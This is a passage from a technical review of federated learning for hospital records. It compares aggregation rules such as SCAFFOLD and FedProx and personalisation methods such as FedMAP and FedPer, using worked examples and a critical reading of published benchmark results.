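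FedNova deals with a different problem, the unequal number of steps that hospitals take when all make the same number of passes through their records. It divides each hospital's movement by its number of steps $\tau_k$ before averaging, then scales the result back up by the weighted average number of steps $\bar\tau$:

$$w^{t+1} = w^t + \bar\tau \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\,\frac{w_k^{t+1}-w^t}{\tau_k}.$$

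In the earlier example, where one hospital has ten times as many records as the other, FedAvg gave the small hospital's optimum a weight of 1.5% instead of 9.1%. FedNova gives it 13.3%, which is closer but too high. It overshoots because the large hospital's steps get shorter as it approaches its own optimum. When all hospitals take the same number of steps, FedNova is identical to FedAvg, so the result in the main example would still be 6.04.

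### Changing the server's step

FedAdagrad, FedAdam and FedYogi leave the local training alone. The server first computes the average update, $\Delta_t = \sum_k (n_k/n)\,w_k^{t+1} - w^t$, and then treats it like a slope in an optimiser that sets a separate step size for each parameter:

$$w^{t+1} = w^t + \eta\,\frac{m_t}{\sqrt{v_t}+\epsilon}.$$

Here $\eta$ is the server's step size, $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero, $m_t$ is the direction of the step, and $v_t$ is a record of the size of past updates.

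| Rule | Direction $m_t$ | Record $v_t$ |
|---|---|---|
| FedAdagrad | $\Delta_t$ | $v_{t-1} + \Delta_t^2$ |
| FedAdam | $\beta_1 m_{t-1} + (1-\beta_1)\Delta_t$ | $\beta_2 v_{t-1} + (1-\beta_2)\Delta_t^2$ |
| FedYogi | as FedAdam | $v_{t-1} - (1-\beta_2)\,\Delta_t^2\,\mathrm{sign}(v_{t-1}-\Delta_t^2)$ |

Suppose the average update is 0.1 for one parameter and 0.001 for another, perhaps because few hospitals record the second variable. With $\eta = 0.01$ and $\epsilon = 0.001$, FedAdagrad's first steps are 0.0099 and 0.005. The updates differ a hundredfold but the steps only twofold, which helps the parameter for a rarely recorded variable catch up but also magnifies noise. FedAdam gives old updates less and less weight, so its steps shrink after a large update and then recover. FedYogi's steps recover more slowly.

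None of these rules removes the bias caused by drift. The model can converge only where the average update is zero, and in the two-hospital example with ten local steps, that point is still 6.04.

These aggregation rules can also make training less stable. With the usual settings ($\beta_1 = 0.9$, $\beta_2=0.99$, and both $m$ and $v$ starting at zero), FedAdam's step would grow from $\eta$ in the first round to $2.1\eta$ around the thirteenth if the average update stayed constant, because $v$ builds up more slowly than $m$. *A Comparative Benchmark of Federated Learning Strategies for Mortality Prediction* reports that FedAdam's loss rose sharply around round 10 and its AUC fell from 0.909 to 0.816 by round 15, before partly recovering. The benchmark attributes this to the same inflated early step, made worse by averaging only five very different clients.

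### Choosing patients and hospitals

FedWeight adjusts for differences in case mix by giving some patients more weight than others. According to *Federated learning for cardiovascular disease prediction*, a systematic review, the hospital that will use the model fits an estimate of how its patients' characteristics are distributed and sends it to the other hospitals. They compare it with their own distributions to work out a weight for each patient, and use these weights in local training. The standard weight for this purpose is

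$$r_k(x) = \frac{P_{\text{target}}(x)}{P_k(x)}.$$

If 60% of the target hospital's patients are over 75 but only 20% of another hospital's are, each older patient at the other hospital counts as three patients and each younger one as half a patient. But an average over 1,000 patients weighted this way is only about as precise as one over 500 unweighted patients, and if a hospital never treats some type of patient, weighting can't make up for the missing records. The method also assumes that $P(y\mid x)$ is the same everywhere, so it can't correct for differences in clinical practice. *Federated Learning Under Covariate Shifts with Generalization Guarantees* proves that, under certain conditions, weighting by such ratios gives a smaller error on new data than ordinary training.

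A federation can also choose its hospitals. Scheltjens, Wamba Momo and colleagues, in *Client Recruitment for Federated Learning in ICU Length of Stay Prediction*, scored 189 eICU hospitals before training began. Each hospital reported its number of patients $n_k$ and the share $q_k$ of them in each of ten length-of-stay bands, which the server compared with the overall shares $q$:

$$\nu_k = 0.5\,\lVert q - q_k\rVert + \frac{0.5}{\sqrt{n_k}}.$$

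A low score means a large hospital with typical stays. The server recruited hospitals from the lowest score upwards until their scores added up to 10% of the total, which gave 54 hospitals.

Recruiting a subset of the hospitals mainly saved training time. When a random tenth of the federation trained in each round, recruitment reduced one recurrent network's average error from 2.26 to 2.21 days and its training time from 1,469 to 965 seconds. When every member trained in every round, the error was 2.27 days with the recruited hospitals and 2.26 with all 189. The full federation also had the lowest error on a logarithmic scale, which gives more weight to short stays.

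Scheltjens and colleagues tested their models on pooled patients from all 189 hospitals. They did not separately report the error at the 135 hospitals they left out of training, which are the small ones and those with unusual stays. Excluding these hospitals could therefore improve the overall figure while making predictions worse for the members with the most to gain.

### Seven rules under one protocol

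Tertulino and colleagues ran the most careful comparison of aggregation rules on hospital records. In both the 12 Boston care units and the 49 eICU hospitals, they predicted death in hospital from demographic and admission details and the averages of 11 laboratory tests over the first 24 hours. They used each rule to train the same small neural network, tuned the rule's settings on validation patients, and kept the model from the round with the best validation AUC-PR. They repeated everything ten times, each time with a new random split of the patients.

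They also tested a rule they call FedCluster. It groups the clients' updates by direction and averages only the largest group, weighting its members equally.

| Rule | AUC, Boston | AUC-PR, Boston | AUC, eICU | AUC-PR, eICU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 0.874 | 0.279 | 0.813 | 0.406 |
| FedProx | 0.877 | 0.276 | 0.815 | 0.408 |
| SCAFFOLD | 0.886 | 0.283 | 0.819 | 0.418 |
| FedAdagrad | 0.878 | 0.277 | 0.812 | 0.404 |
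| FedAdam | 0.876 | 0.272 | 0.810 | 0.406 |
| FedYogi | 0.876 | 0.272 | 0.810 | 0.406 |
| FedCluster | 0.867 | 0.264 | 0.812 | 0.405 |
| Pooled, deaths not weighted | 0.888 | 0.294 | 0.818 | 0.417 |
| Pooled, deaths weighted | 0.886 | 0.285 | 0.817 | 0.413 |

SCAFFOLD had the highest AUC in all ten repetitions in both federations. Its lead over FedAvg was 0.012 in Boston and 0.006 in eICU. Its lead over FedAvg in AUC-PR in Boston was only 0.004, which could be due to chance.

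Across the 49 hospitals, SCAFFOLD matched the pooled model, with an AUC difference of 0.001 and a confidence interval from 0.000 to 0.003. In Boston, it equalled the pooled model that gave deaths the same extra weight, but scored slightly lower than the pooled model trained without that weighting, by 0.0015 in AUC and 0.011 in AUC-PR.

SCAFFOLD came first in 17 of 18 configurations, which varied the clients, the length of local training, the number of rounds and the model. The exception was an eICU federation with one extra client made up of the 158 remaining hospitals, where FedProx scored 0.819 and SCAFFOLD 0.815. When only a fifth of the eICU hospitals trained in each round, SCAFFOLD barely led FedProx, 0.813 to 0.812, possibly because a hospital's stored correction is several rounds old by the time that hospital next takes part.

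Other choices changed the AUC more than the aggregation rule did. Replacing the neural network with logistic regression lowered SCAFFOLD's AUC by 0.025 in Boston and 0.032 in eICU. Adding first-day physiological data, such as heart rate and level of consciousness, raised its eICU AUC from 0.819 to 0.878.

The ten repetitions all use the same American patients, reshuffled each time, so their narrow confidence intervals provide little evidence of how the rules would rank in another country. Tertulino and colleagues also simulated the federations on one machine, where no hospital drops out or sends its update late.

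### What produced SCAFFOLD's lead

SCAFFOLD had an advantage unrelated to drift. The other rules trained locally with Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step for each parameter, and kept its base step size fixed. SCAFFOLD used plain gradient descent with a step size that the researchers tuned. They therefore added a control that averages like FedAvg but trains locally with plain gradient descent and its own tuned step size.

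| | Boston | eICU |
|---|---|---|
| FedAvg with Adam | 0.874 | 0.813 |
| FedAvg with tuned gradient descent | 0.878 | 0.816 |
| SCAFFOLD | 0.886 | 0.819 |

The change of optimiser accounts for about two fifths of SCAFFOLD's lead in AUC, and the drift correction accounts for the rest. The tuning was unequal, though, with one configuration for FedAvg and, for SCAFFOLD, 12 in Boston and 14 in eICU. A wider search might therefore bring the adaptive rules or FedCluster closer to SCAFFOLD.

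Tuning matters when using SCAFFOLD. Its best local step size was 0.01 in Boston and 1 in eICU. With a common default of 0.03, its AUC on the eICU tuning split was 0.023 lower than with the best step size. A loss of that size would have put it behind every other rule.

SCAFFOLD also fails with the wrong optimiser. When Tertulino and colleagues combined it with Adam in Boston, the model collapsed within three rounds. Adam divides each slope by its recent typical size, so a small slope produces almost as long a step as a large one. SCAFFOLD's correction is constant within a round, so after this division it still pushes the parameters the same way at every step. The Emergency Department takes more than 1,500 local steps per round, so a constant push at Adam's step size of 0.001 could shift a parameter by about 1.5, many times the usual size of a weight in such a network.

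The Emergency Department has 78.7% of the stays in the Boston federation, and the smallest unit takes about six steps per round. FedNova was designed for this kind of imbalance, but the comparison did not include it.

Tertulino and colleagues conclude that the choice of rule matters more because one client dominates than because clients differ. The best and worst rules were 0.019 apart in Boston and 0.009 apart in eICU, where no hospital dominates. But the Boston units also differ far more in mortality, so either explanation could account for the larger gap. Dividing the Emergency Department at random into four clients hardly changed SCAFFOLD's lead over FedAvg, which was 0.010 after the split. This doesn't settle the question either, because the four clients together have the same weight and the same kind of patients as before. The split raised FedCluster's AUC from 0.867 to 0.875. Its equal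 weighting had previously given the department no more weight than the smallest unit.

The choice of rule made little difference once the units adapted the finished model. One extra training pass through each unit's own records raised the Boston AUC by 0.003 for SCAFFOLD and by 0.010 to 0.024 for the other six rules. All seven then scored between 0.885 and 0.891, with FedCluster slightly ahead of SCAFFOLD. In eICU, the extra pass added at most 0.002. A hospital that can adapt the model itself may therefore not need a sophisticated aggregation rule.

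SCAFFOLD's AUC was at least as high as FedAvg's in every demographic group the study examined, which covered both sexes, two age groups and five racial and ethnic categories in each database. The largest difference was for Hispanic patients in Boston, 0.906 against 0.853, but the test sets averaged only 66 deaths in that group. SCAFFOLD's AUC still differed between groups. In Boston it was 0.908 for patients under 65 and 0.837 for older ones, and in eICU it was 0.839 and 0.788. Some of that is expected, since age is a strong predictor and helps a model less within a narrower age range.

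### How the test protocol can outweigh the rule

Tertulino and colleagues also measured how much the AUC depends on decisions that have nothing to do with aggregation.

| Source of difference in AUC | Boston | eICU |
|---|---|---|
| Best rule compared with worst | 0.019 | 0.009 |
| Adding predictors coded at discharge | +0.038 | not tested |
| Oversampling deaths within each client | −0.012 to −0.074 | about −0.019 on average |
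| Reporting the last round instead of the best | up to −0.084 | negligible |

The discharge-coded predictors were the numbers of diagnosis and procedure codes for the stay. These counts summarise how ill a patient was, but staff assign the codes at discharge, so a model predicting after 24 hours could not have them. The two counts alone gave an AUC of 0.834. The researchers measured the effect of these predictors with a pooled decision-tree model, so it isn't strictly comparable with the other rows.

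Oversampling, a common response to rare outcomes, lowered both AUC and AUC-PR for all seven rules in both federations. In Boston, it hurt SCAFFOLD least and FedCluster most. The method, SMOTE-Tomek, creates synthetic deaths by interpolating between similar patients who died, then removes pairs of near-identical patients with opposite outcomes. A single client may have few real deaths to interpolate between. The Discharge Lounge had 119 in its training data, and SMOTE-Tomek added 34,347 synthetic ones. The synthetic cases probably repeat the peculiarities of the few real deaths, and averaging then spreads those peculiarities to every client.

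FedAvg's late decline in Boston accounts for the last row of the table. FedProx also declined late, losing 0.070, but the other rules lost less than 0.013. SCAFFOLD reached its best validation score at round 41 on average and stayed near it. A study that reported last-round scores would find a very large advantage for SCAFFOLD over FedAvg, but stopping FedAvg early would have removed most of that advantage.

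### Repairing distorted risks

In the main comparison, each client weighted its deaths by the ratio of survivors to deaths, up to a maximum of 20. This makes a model overstate risk in a predictable way. A weight of 20 multiplies the predicted odds of death by about 20, so a patient with a true risk of 2% gets a prediction of about 29%.

Platt scaling reverses the distortion. It fits a logistic regression with two parameters, $a$ and $b$, to the model's predictions $p$ for the validation patients:

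$$\operatorname{logit}(p') = a + b\,\operatorname{logit}(p), \qquad \operatorname{logit}(p) = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

With $b = 1$ and $a = -\ln 20 = -3.0$, the prediction of 29% returns to 2%. The unscaled models needed a shift of between −2.6 and −3.0 in Boston, where most units' weights were at or near the limit of 20. In eICU, where survivors outnumber deaths by about nine to one, they needed a shift of about −2.2, which is $-\ln 9$. Class weighting therefore explains nearly all of the miscalibration.

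After scaling, the average gap between predicted and observed risk fell from about 0.15 to 0.001 or 0.002 in Boston, and from 0.27 to 0.006 in eICU. The AUC stayed the same. The Brier score, or average squared error, matched that of models trained without weighting. Those models also ranked patients about as well, so the weighting had brought little benefit.

The distortion was worst in Boston for FedAdagrad with oversampling, which had an AUC of 0.820 but predicted an average 72% risk of death for patients who survived. At a threshold of 50%, it would have flagged 84% of patients as likely to die, and only 2.9% of those flagged died.

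The researchers fitted one correction to all clients' validation patients together. In a real network, hospitals could fit it without sharing records, by sending the server the slopes for just two parameters. A single correction cannot remove errors that cancel out across hospitals.

### Earlier rankings reconsidered

These results change the interpretation of two earlier comparisons. *Federated Learning for Electronic Health Records* (Dang, Lan and colleagues, 2022) tested six rules on eICU data, predicting death in hospital at 20 hospitals and kidney injury within the next hour at 28. One of the rules, FedAvgM, adds momentum to FedAvg, so each server step includes part of the previous ones.

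| Model | AUC, death | AUC, kidney injury |
|---|---|---|
| Local | 0.833 | 0.709 |
| FedAvg | 0.901 | 0.724 |
| FedAvgM | 0.906 | 0.725 |
| FedProx | 0.895 | 0.691 |
| FedAdagrad | 0.893 | 0.720 |
| FedAdam | 0.890 | 0.716 |
| FedYogi | 0.895 | 0.732 |
| Pooled | 0.918 | 0.735 |

Dang and colleagues concluded that simple averaging works particularly well on such records, and Tertulino and colleagues summarise the result by ranking FedAvg and FedAvgM first and FedProx last. The scores don't fully match this ranking. FedYogi was best for kidney injury, and FedAdam had the lowest AUC for death, although FedProx had the lowest AUC-PR. The order for death is also uncertain, because each rule was run only once and FedAvg's confidence interval, 0.882 to 0.921, includes all the other rules' scores.

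FedProx's result for kidney injury stands out more because it was worse than local training. Dang and colleagues suggest that eICU hospitals are too alike to benefit from the penalty. That could explain why performance didn't improve, but hardly why it got worse. In the newer study, FedProx with a tuned $\mu$ came second on eICU.

A more likely cause is a strong penalty combined with short training. The kidney-injury models trained for only four rounds, and the study did not report the value of $\mu$. In the two-hospital example, FedProx with $\mu = 10$ moves only from 0 to 4.29 in four rounds, although it would eventually reach 7.59. FedAvg with full local training reaches 5 after the first round.

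Tertulino and colleagues also object that the 2022 study took its federated models from the last round and its pooled model from the best one. The criticism is fair, but their own results suggest that this mismatch made little difference, because the choice of round was unimportant in eICU. It might have mattered more in the 2022 study, where hospitals made up to ten passes through their records per round instead of three.

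The case against *A Comparative Benchmark of Federated Learning Strategies for Mortality Prediction* is much stronger. It ranked FedProx first and FedAvg last on the five largest Boston care units. Its predictors included the discharge-coded counts, its clients oversampled patients who died, and it reported results from the fiftieth round. The newer study, which has the same first author, tested the same five units and made none of these choices.

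| Rule | AUC, earlier benchmark | AUC, newer study |
|---|---|---|
| FedProx | 0.897 | 0.885 |
| FedAdagrad | 0.890 | 0.886 |
| FedAdam | 0.885 | 0.882 |
| FedCluster | 0.873 | 0.875 |
| FedAvg | 0.857 | 0.882 |

FedProx's lead over FedAvg shrank from 0.040 to 0.003. The choice of round appears to be a major reason, based on the benchmark's own training curves. In the plotted run, FedAvg's AUC was 0.909 after the first round, higher than FedProx's final 0.898, and then fell to 0.856.

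In the benchmark, pooled training also reached an AUC of 0.929, which was 0.032 higher than the best federated model. But all the federated models used oversampling, and that pooled model did not. With oversampling, pooled training scored 0.886, below FedProx. Much of the apparent loss from keeping records apart may therefore have come from oversampling, which adds synthetic patients to the training data.

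## When does adapting the shared model to each hospital help?

In the two-hospital example, even a perfect aggregation rule gives hospital A a shared value of 8, when its own optimum is 0. To personalise the model, hospital A starts from the shared value and moves part of the way towards the value estimated from its own patients' data.

How far it should move depends on how noisy the local estimate is. Take again the hospital that estimates an average outcome from 100 patients, within a pool of 1,000 whose true mean differs from the hospital's by $\delta$. If the hospital gives its own average a weight of $a$ and the pool's average a weight of $1-a$, its expected squared error is

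$$0.1 + 0.9\,a^2 + (1-a)^2\,\delta^2,$$

which is lowest at $a = \delta^2/(\delta^2+0.9)$.

| Distance δ | Error of own average | Error of pool's average | Error halfway between | Lowest error (weight on own average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.10 (0%) |
| 0.3 | 1.00 | 0.19 | 0.35 | 0.18 (9%) |
| 0.95 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.55 | 0.55 (50%) |
| 3 | 1.00 | 9.10 | 2.58 | 0.92 (91%) |

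Adaptation helps most at the break-even distance of 0.95, where it nearly halves the error. A hospital that closely resembles the pool gains almost nothing over using the pool's average, and a very unusual hospital gains little over using its own average. The wrong amount of adaptation does harm; for example, adapting halfway triples the error for a hospital that doesn't differ from the pool at all.

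### What each design keeps local

| Design | Shared | Local | Difference it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | The whole model, until federated training ends | A copy that the hospital trains further | Most moderate differences, given enough local outcomes |
| FedPer, FedRep | Lower layers | Output layer | Outcome frequency, or the relation between findings and outcome |
| FedBN | Everything except the normalisation layers | Normalisation layers | Instruments, scanners and other measurement differences |
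| Ditto | A complete shared model | A second complete model, held close to the shared one | Differences spread over the whole model |
| Clustering | One model per cluster | Usually nothing | A few distinct types of hospital or patient |

Fine-tuning is the simplest way to adapt the shared model. After the last round, each hospital trains the model a little longer on its own records. In the two-hospital example, with a step size of 0.1, hospital A's model moves from 8 to 3.8 in seven steps, about halfway to its own optimum. The number of steps therefore sets the balance between the shared and local models, as the weight $a$ does.

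FedPer divides the network in two. The lower layers turn a patient's measurements into a short list of numbers, and the output layer combines those numbers into a predicted risk. Each hospital trains both parts together but sends only the lower layers to the server. FedRep does the same, except that each hospital trains the output layer first and then the lower layers.

A private output layer can adjust for different death rates. If patients otherwise look alike, hospitals with death rates of 3% and 15% need intercepts that differ by 1.74 on the log-odds scale. Changing the intercept corrects the predicted risks but not the ranking of patients. The hospital also has to learn different weights to correct the ranking.

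FedBN keeps each hospital's normalisation layers private. These layers subtract the mean of each internal signal, divide by its standard deviation, and then apply a learned scale and shift. If one hospital's analyser reads every lactate value 0.5 mmol/L too high, subtracting the hospital's own mean removes the error. It would also remove a real difference of 0.5 mmol/L between a hospital with sicker patients and one with healthier patients. The private shift can restore that difference, but only if the hospital has enough outcomes to learn from.

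*Learning Across the Divide* gives hospitals that record different variables their own private input layers, as PiXTime does for different sampling intervals. It also lets each hospital choose which shared parameters to adopt.

Ditto trains a shared model in the usual way. Each hospital also trains a model of its own, with a penalty for straying from the shared one. The survey *Efficient Medical Image Segmentation in Multisensor Imaging* gives the general form of this objective:

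$$\min_{v_k}\; F_k(v_k) + \frac{\mu}{2}\,\lVert v_k - w\rVert^2.$$

Here $F_k$ is hospital $k$'s loss, $v_k$ is its personalised model and $w$ is the shared model. Ditto uses the same penalty as FedProx, but each hospital keeps its own penalised model for making predictions instead of averaging it with the others into one model.

In the example with 100 patients, if the loss is half the average squared error, a penalty of $\mu$ gives the hospital's own average a weight of $1/(1+\mu)$. The best penalty at a distance of $\delta$ is $\mu = 0.9/\delta^2$, which is 10 when $\delta = 0.3$ and 0.1 when $\delta = 3$. A federation that uses one penalty for every hospital will therefore adapt the model too much for some and too little for others.

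### FedMAP and the 25 donation centres

FedMAP turns the penalty into a statistical assumption about how hospitals differ. Zhang, Esteve-Yagüe and colleagues (2024), in *FedMAP*, treat the shared model as the centre of a bell-shaped distribution from which the hospitals' models come. Each round has four steps:

1. The server sends the shared model $\gamma$ to every hospital.
2. Each hospital finds the parameters $\theta_k$ that minimise its average loss plus $\lVert\theta_k-\gamma\rVert^2/(2\sigma^2)$. This is the Ditto penalty with $\mu = 1/\sigma^2$.
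3. The hospital keeps $\theta_k$ as its personalised model. It sends the server a copy with a weight, which is the probability that $\theta_k$ gives to the hospital's data multiplied by the density of the bell curve at $\theta_k$.
4. The server averages the models with these weights to get the next $\gamma$.

A hospital's model gets more weight if it fits that hospital's data well and stays close to the shared model. Taken literally, this rule would give the smallest hospital practically all the weight, because the probability of a whole dataset shrinks with every patient. At an average log loss of 0.3, that probability is $e^{-30}$ for 100 patients and $e^{-300}$ for 1,000. A workable version has to rescale these probabilities, for example by using the average per patient.

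Later versions replace the bell curve with a learned penalty. Part of this penalty comes from a small neural network whose output is a convex function of the model's parameters, and the server adjusts the network after each round. In principle, the penalty can then be weak for parameters that differ between hospitals and strong for the others.

*Building Privacy-and-Security-Focused Federated Learning Infrastructure for Global Multi-Centre Healthcare Research* reports the best-known health result, on detecting iron deficiency (ferritin below 15 µg/L) from a routine blood count. The study used 54,446 samples from 35,315 blood donors at 25 English centres.

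| | Local | FedMAP | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean AUC | 0.845 | 0.872 | 0.872 |
| Standard deviation between centres | 0.029 | 0.020 | – |
| Range of regional medians | 0.759–0.876 | 0.844–0.909 | – |

The average gain from FedMAP was 0.027 (confidence interval 0.019 to 0.036). The one centre that did not gain already had the highest local AUC, 0.898, and lost only slightly.

The researchers installed their platform at five institutions in four countries, but they trained the 25-centre model by simulating a federation on data from a finished trial, INTERVAL.

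The result is better evidence for federation than for personalisation. The pooled model, a single model for all centres, had the same mean AUC as the 25 personalised models. The donors were volunteers in one trial with one protocol, so their centres probably differed too little to need separate models. The study did not test fine-tuning or FedAvg, and FedAvg might have done as well.

The smaller spread between centres also calls for some caution. The study reports a correlation of −0.74 between a centre's local AUC and its gain, but this largely restates the smaller spread, since the spread can't shrink unless low scores rise more than high ones. Some of the spread is also due to chance. An average centre had about 2,200 samples. Even if it had set aside 1,000 for testing, with 190 cases of iron deficiency, its AUC would have had a standard error of about 0.018.

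### Two sites that differ much more

Zhang, Deltadahl and colleagues (2026) then ran a harder test on the institutions' own systems. In *Embedding-Based Federated Learning with Runtime Governance for Iron Deficiency Prediction*, they trained a model across Amsterdam University Medical Centre and NHS Blood and Transplant (NHSBT), which collects blood in England. The NHSBT data again came from the INTERVAL trial, but this time they formed a single client. In the training data, 2.8% of Amsterdam's samples and 19.5% of NHSBT's showed iron deficiency.

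The label also means different things at the two sites. Inflammation raises ferritin, so a hospital patient who lacks iron can still have a ferritin level above 15, while a donor with the same iron stores would fall below it. The median ferritin of people labelled as having enough iron was 602 in Amsterdam and 39 among the donors. $P(y\mid x)$ is therefore likely to differ between the sites, and Avent and colleagues expected personalisation to matter most in that case.

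| Method | AUC, Amsterdam | AUC, NHSBT | Balanced accuracy, Amsterdam | Balanced accuracy, NHSBT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local | 0.947 | 0.856 | 0.896 | 0.734 |
| FedAvg | 0.938 | 0.843 | 0.844 | 0.772 |
| FedProx | 0.945 | 0.849 | 0.854 | 0.777 |
| FedMAP | 0.959 | 0.867 | 0.890 | 0.788 |

Balanced accuracy averages the share of cases a model detects and the share of non-cases it correctly identifies. It depends on the chosen threshold, which may be why the local model kept a small lead in Amsterdam.

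Both sites ranked patients less accurately with FedAvg than with a model trained only on their own data, and more accurately with FedMAP. The researchers attribute FedAvg's poor results to its weighting by sample size, which favours Amsterdam. But that doesn't explain why Amsterdam's rankings also got worse. A simpler explanation is that the two sites had different tasks, and a single set of parameters suited neither.

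FedMAP's weights may not have differed much from FedAvg's. FedAvg weights sites by sample count, so Amsterdam, with 59% of the training samples, would get 59% of the weight. A model that always predicted the site's rate of iron deficiency would have an average log loss of 0.13 in Amsterdam and 0.49 at NHSBT, because iron deficiency was rarer in Amsterdam and rare outcomes are easier to predict on average. If FedMAP based its weights on per-patient probabilities, that difference alone would also give Amsterdam 59% of the weight. In that case, the benefit probably came from letting each site keep its own model.

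The size of the gain is less certain than the published intervals suggest. The confidence interval for Amsterdam's AUC is ±0.0075 for the local model but only ±0.0004 for FedMAP. Zhang and colleagues tested both models on the same patients, so the two intervals cannot both measure the uncertainty from the choice of patients. They ran no paired significance tests and did not assess calibration.

### A private output layer for readmissions

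*Personalized Federated Framework for OMOP-CDM MultiHospital Data*, a poster by Manjah, Remacle and colleagues, compares FedPer with FedAvg for predicting readmission within 30 days. They tested both methods on MIMIC-IV, which they divided into artificial clients, and on Synthea, a set of synthetic patient records. A lower α means the clients differ more. Each cell gives the mean score over clients, followed by the worst client's score.

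| Model | MIMIC-IV, α = 0.7 | MIMIC-IV, α = 2 | Synthea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local | 0.762 / 0.717 | 0.731 / 0.716 | 0.680 / 0.669 |
| FedAvg | 0.806 / 0.757 | 0.842 / 0.839 | 0.696 / 0.685 |
| FedPer | 0.831 / 0.822 | 0.841 / 0.836 | 0.680 / 0.673 |

FedPer raised the worst client's score from 0.757 to 0.822 and nearly eliminated the differences between clients' scores under the stronger skew, but it was no better than FedAvg under the milder one. On the synthetic records, it only matched the local models. Pooled training reached 0.75 on those records, so the clients could have learned more from one another.

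The scores appear to be accuracies for MIMIC-IV and AUCs for Synthea. If so, FedPer's lead on MIMIC-IV does not necessarily mean it ranks patients by risk better, since a private output layer can raise accuracy just by learning how common readmission is at each client. But the local models could learn that too, and their mean score was only 0.762, so the shared lower layers must also have helped.

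### One model per cluster

Clustering is one of the older approaches to differences between hospitals. Huang and Liu (2019), in *Patient Clustering Improves Efficiency of Federated Machine Learning to predict mortality*, took 560 patients from each of 50 eICU hospitals and predicted death in the unit from the drugs given in the first 48 hours. They grouped patients in three steps:

1. The hospitals jointly trained an encoder, a network that compresses 1,399 yes-or-no drug variables into a short list of numbers.
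2. Each hospital sent the server the average of its patients' encodings, and the server found cluster centres among the 50 averages.
3. The hospitals trained one model for each cluster. The server weighted each hospital's update by the number of its patients who belonged to that cluster.

Researchers tested the models on other patients from the same hospitals, then repeated the training with 35 hospitals and tested on the other 15.

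| Models | AUC, same hospitals | Rounds needed | AUC, new hospitals |
|---|---|---|---|
| One shared model | 0.690 | 101 | 0.652 |
| 5 clusters | 0.698 | 75 | 0.658 |
| 10 clusters | 0.699 | 57 | 0.663 |
| 15 clusters | 0.694 | 46 | 0.652 |
| As many clusters as hospitals | 0.691 | 33 | 0.648 |
| Pooled | 0.737 | – | 0.681 |

Using five clusters closed only about a fifth of the gap between the shared and pooled models. Even that gain could be due to chance, because the test set contained roughly 400 deaths, which gives each AUC a standard error of about 0.015. Part of that error cancels when the models are compared, since they were tested on the same patients. The faster training is a clearer benefit.

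The design may have limited the gain. As Huang and Liu describe the algorithm, each hospital trained every cluster's model on all its patients, for example using cardiac patients to train the model for neurological ones, so the models differed only through the server's weights.

Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A personalized federated learning approach to enhance joint modeling*, used a more recent method, FedGMC, to predict kidney injury in eICU. FedGMC fits a mixture of bell-shaped distributions to the data and fixes the number of clusters before federated training begins, so the whole federation doesn't have to be run once for each candidate number. They report that FedGMC reduced the risk of a hospital ending up worse off after joining. They also report that it did best overall when they combined results across two classifiers and two performance measures, though a combined ranking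 can hide individual comparisons that FedGMC lost.

### Is it better than fine-tuning?

Elaborate personalisation does not reliably beat even an unadapted shared model. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *FHBench*, compared seven methods on nine medical datasets, each divided among 20 simulated clients with very different outcome frequencies (α = 0.1). Three of the methods were established forms of personalisation:

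- APFL mixes a private model with the shared one.
- APPLE lets each client learn how much weight to give to each other client's model.
- FedALA learns, parameter by parameter, how much of the shared model to adopt.

The fourth, EPFL, was their own. It starts from a large pre-trained network and represents the change to each weight matrix as the product of two thin matrices, $B$ and $A$. For a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix, clients train 16,000 numbers instead of a million. Each client keeps $B$ private, and the server averages $A$ with more weight on clients whose $B$ is similar. The table shows accuracy in percent on six of the datasets.

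| Dataset | FedAvg | APFL | APPLE | FedALA | EPFL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CT slices, axial | 86.8 | 83.6 | 86.5 | 87.0 | 88.0 |
| CT slices, coronal | 76.1 | 73.1 | 76.0 | 74.8 | 79.3 |
| CT slices, sagittal | 67.0 | 67.5 | 68.6 | 68.4 | 71.4 |
| Medical abstracts | 73.3 | 54.3 | 71.6 | 73.8 | 74.3 |
| Breathing sounds | 67.1 | 75.3 | 73.8 | 67.7 | 75.7 |
| Children's breathing sounds | 77.8 | 75.9 | 78.0 | 76.6 | 78.2 |

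The three established personalisation methods beat FedAvg in 9 of 18 comparisons, even though the clients differed strongly, which should have favoured personalisation. APFL gained 8 points over FedAvg on one set of breathing sounds but lost 19 on the medical abstracts. EPFL came first throughout, but the team proposing it also designed the benchmark. The team did not report results for models trained only on each client's own data, so the benchmark doesn't show whether any client gained by joining.

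A small imaging test of FedBN was no more encouraging. *Federated CT foundation models for multi-center detection of lymph node metastasis* reports results for 32 pancreatic-cancer patients in Berlin, 22 of whom had cancer in their lymph nodes. FedBN detected one of the 22 and correctly classified nine of the other ten as negative. FedAvg detected 21 but classified none of the ten correctly. Both had a balanced accuracy just below the 0.5 expected from guessing, and pooled training reached only 0.554. Private normalisation evidently switched the model from labelling almost every patient positive to labelling almost every patient negative, without making it better at telling the two groups apart.

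None of these comparisons includes a FedAvg model that each client fine-tuned afterwards, and the abstract of the FedGMC study doesn't mention one. Personalised methods end with training on the client's own data, while FedAvg ends with an average, so some of their lead may come from that final local training alone. In the Boston federation of Tertulino and colleagues, one extra training pass through each unit's records raised the AUC by 0.010 to 0.024 for every rule except SCAFFOLD. FedMAP's lead over FedAvg was 0.021 in Amsterdam and 0.024 at NHSBT. The data are too different for a direct comparison, but fine-tuning could plausibly have achieved most of FedMAP's gain.

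Fine-tuning helped the Boston units, which differ widely in death rates, but hardly helped the eICU hospitals, which are more alike. At the donation centres, one pooled model did as well as 25 personalised ones. These results fit the calculation for averages, in which adaptation helps when hospitals differ substantially and have enough patients to estimate the difference.

### What adaptation costs

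A hospital with few outcomes can easily overfit its model to chance patterns in its data. Fine-tuning the network that Zhang and colleagues trained in Amsterdam would adjust all 41,601 parameters, while a private output layer has only 65 and the private normalisation layers have 384 learned parameters. Small hospitals can limit overfitting by adapting only these layers, stopping early or using a strong penalty. For federated training in general, Mehrjou and colleagues found that smaller batches avoided overfitting when many eICU hospitals had few patients.

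A hospital also needs data to choose how much to adapt the model. It has to set aside some patients' data to decide when to stop training or which penalty to use, which is hard when it has few outcomes. The server could use the combined results to choose one setting for all hospitals, but the right penalty can differ a hundredfold between them, as in the example of averages.

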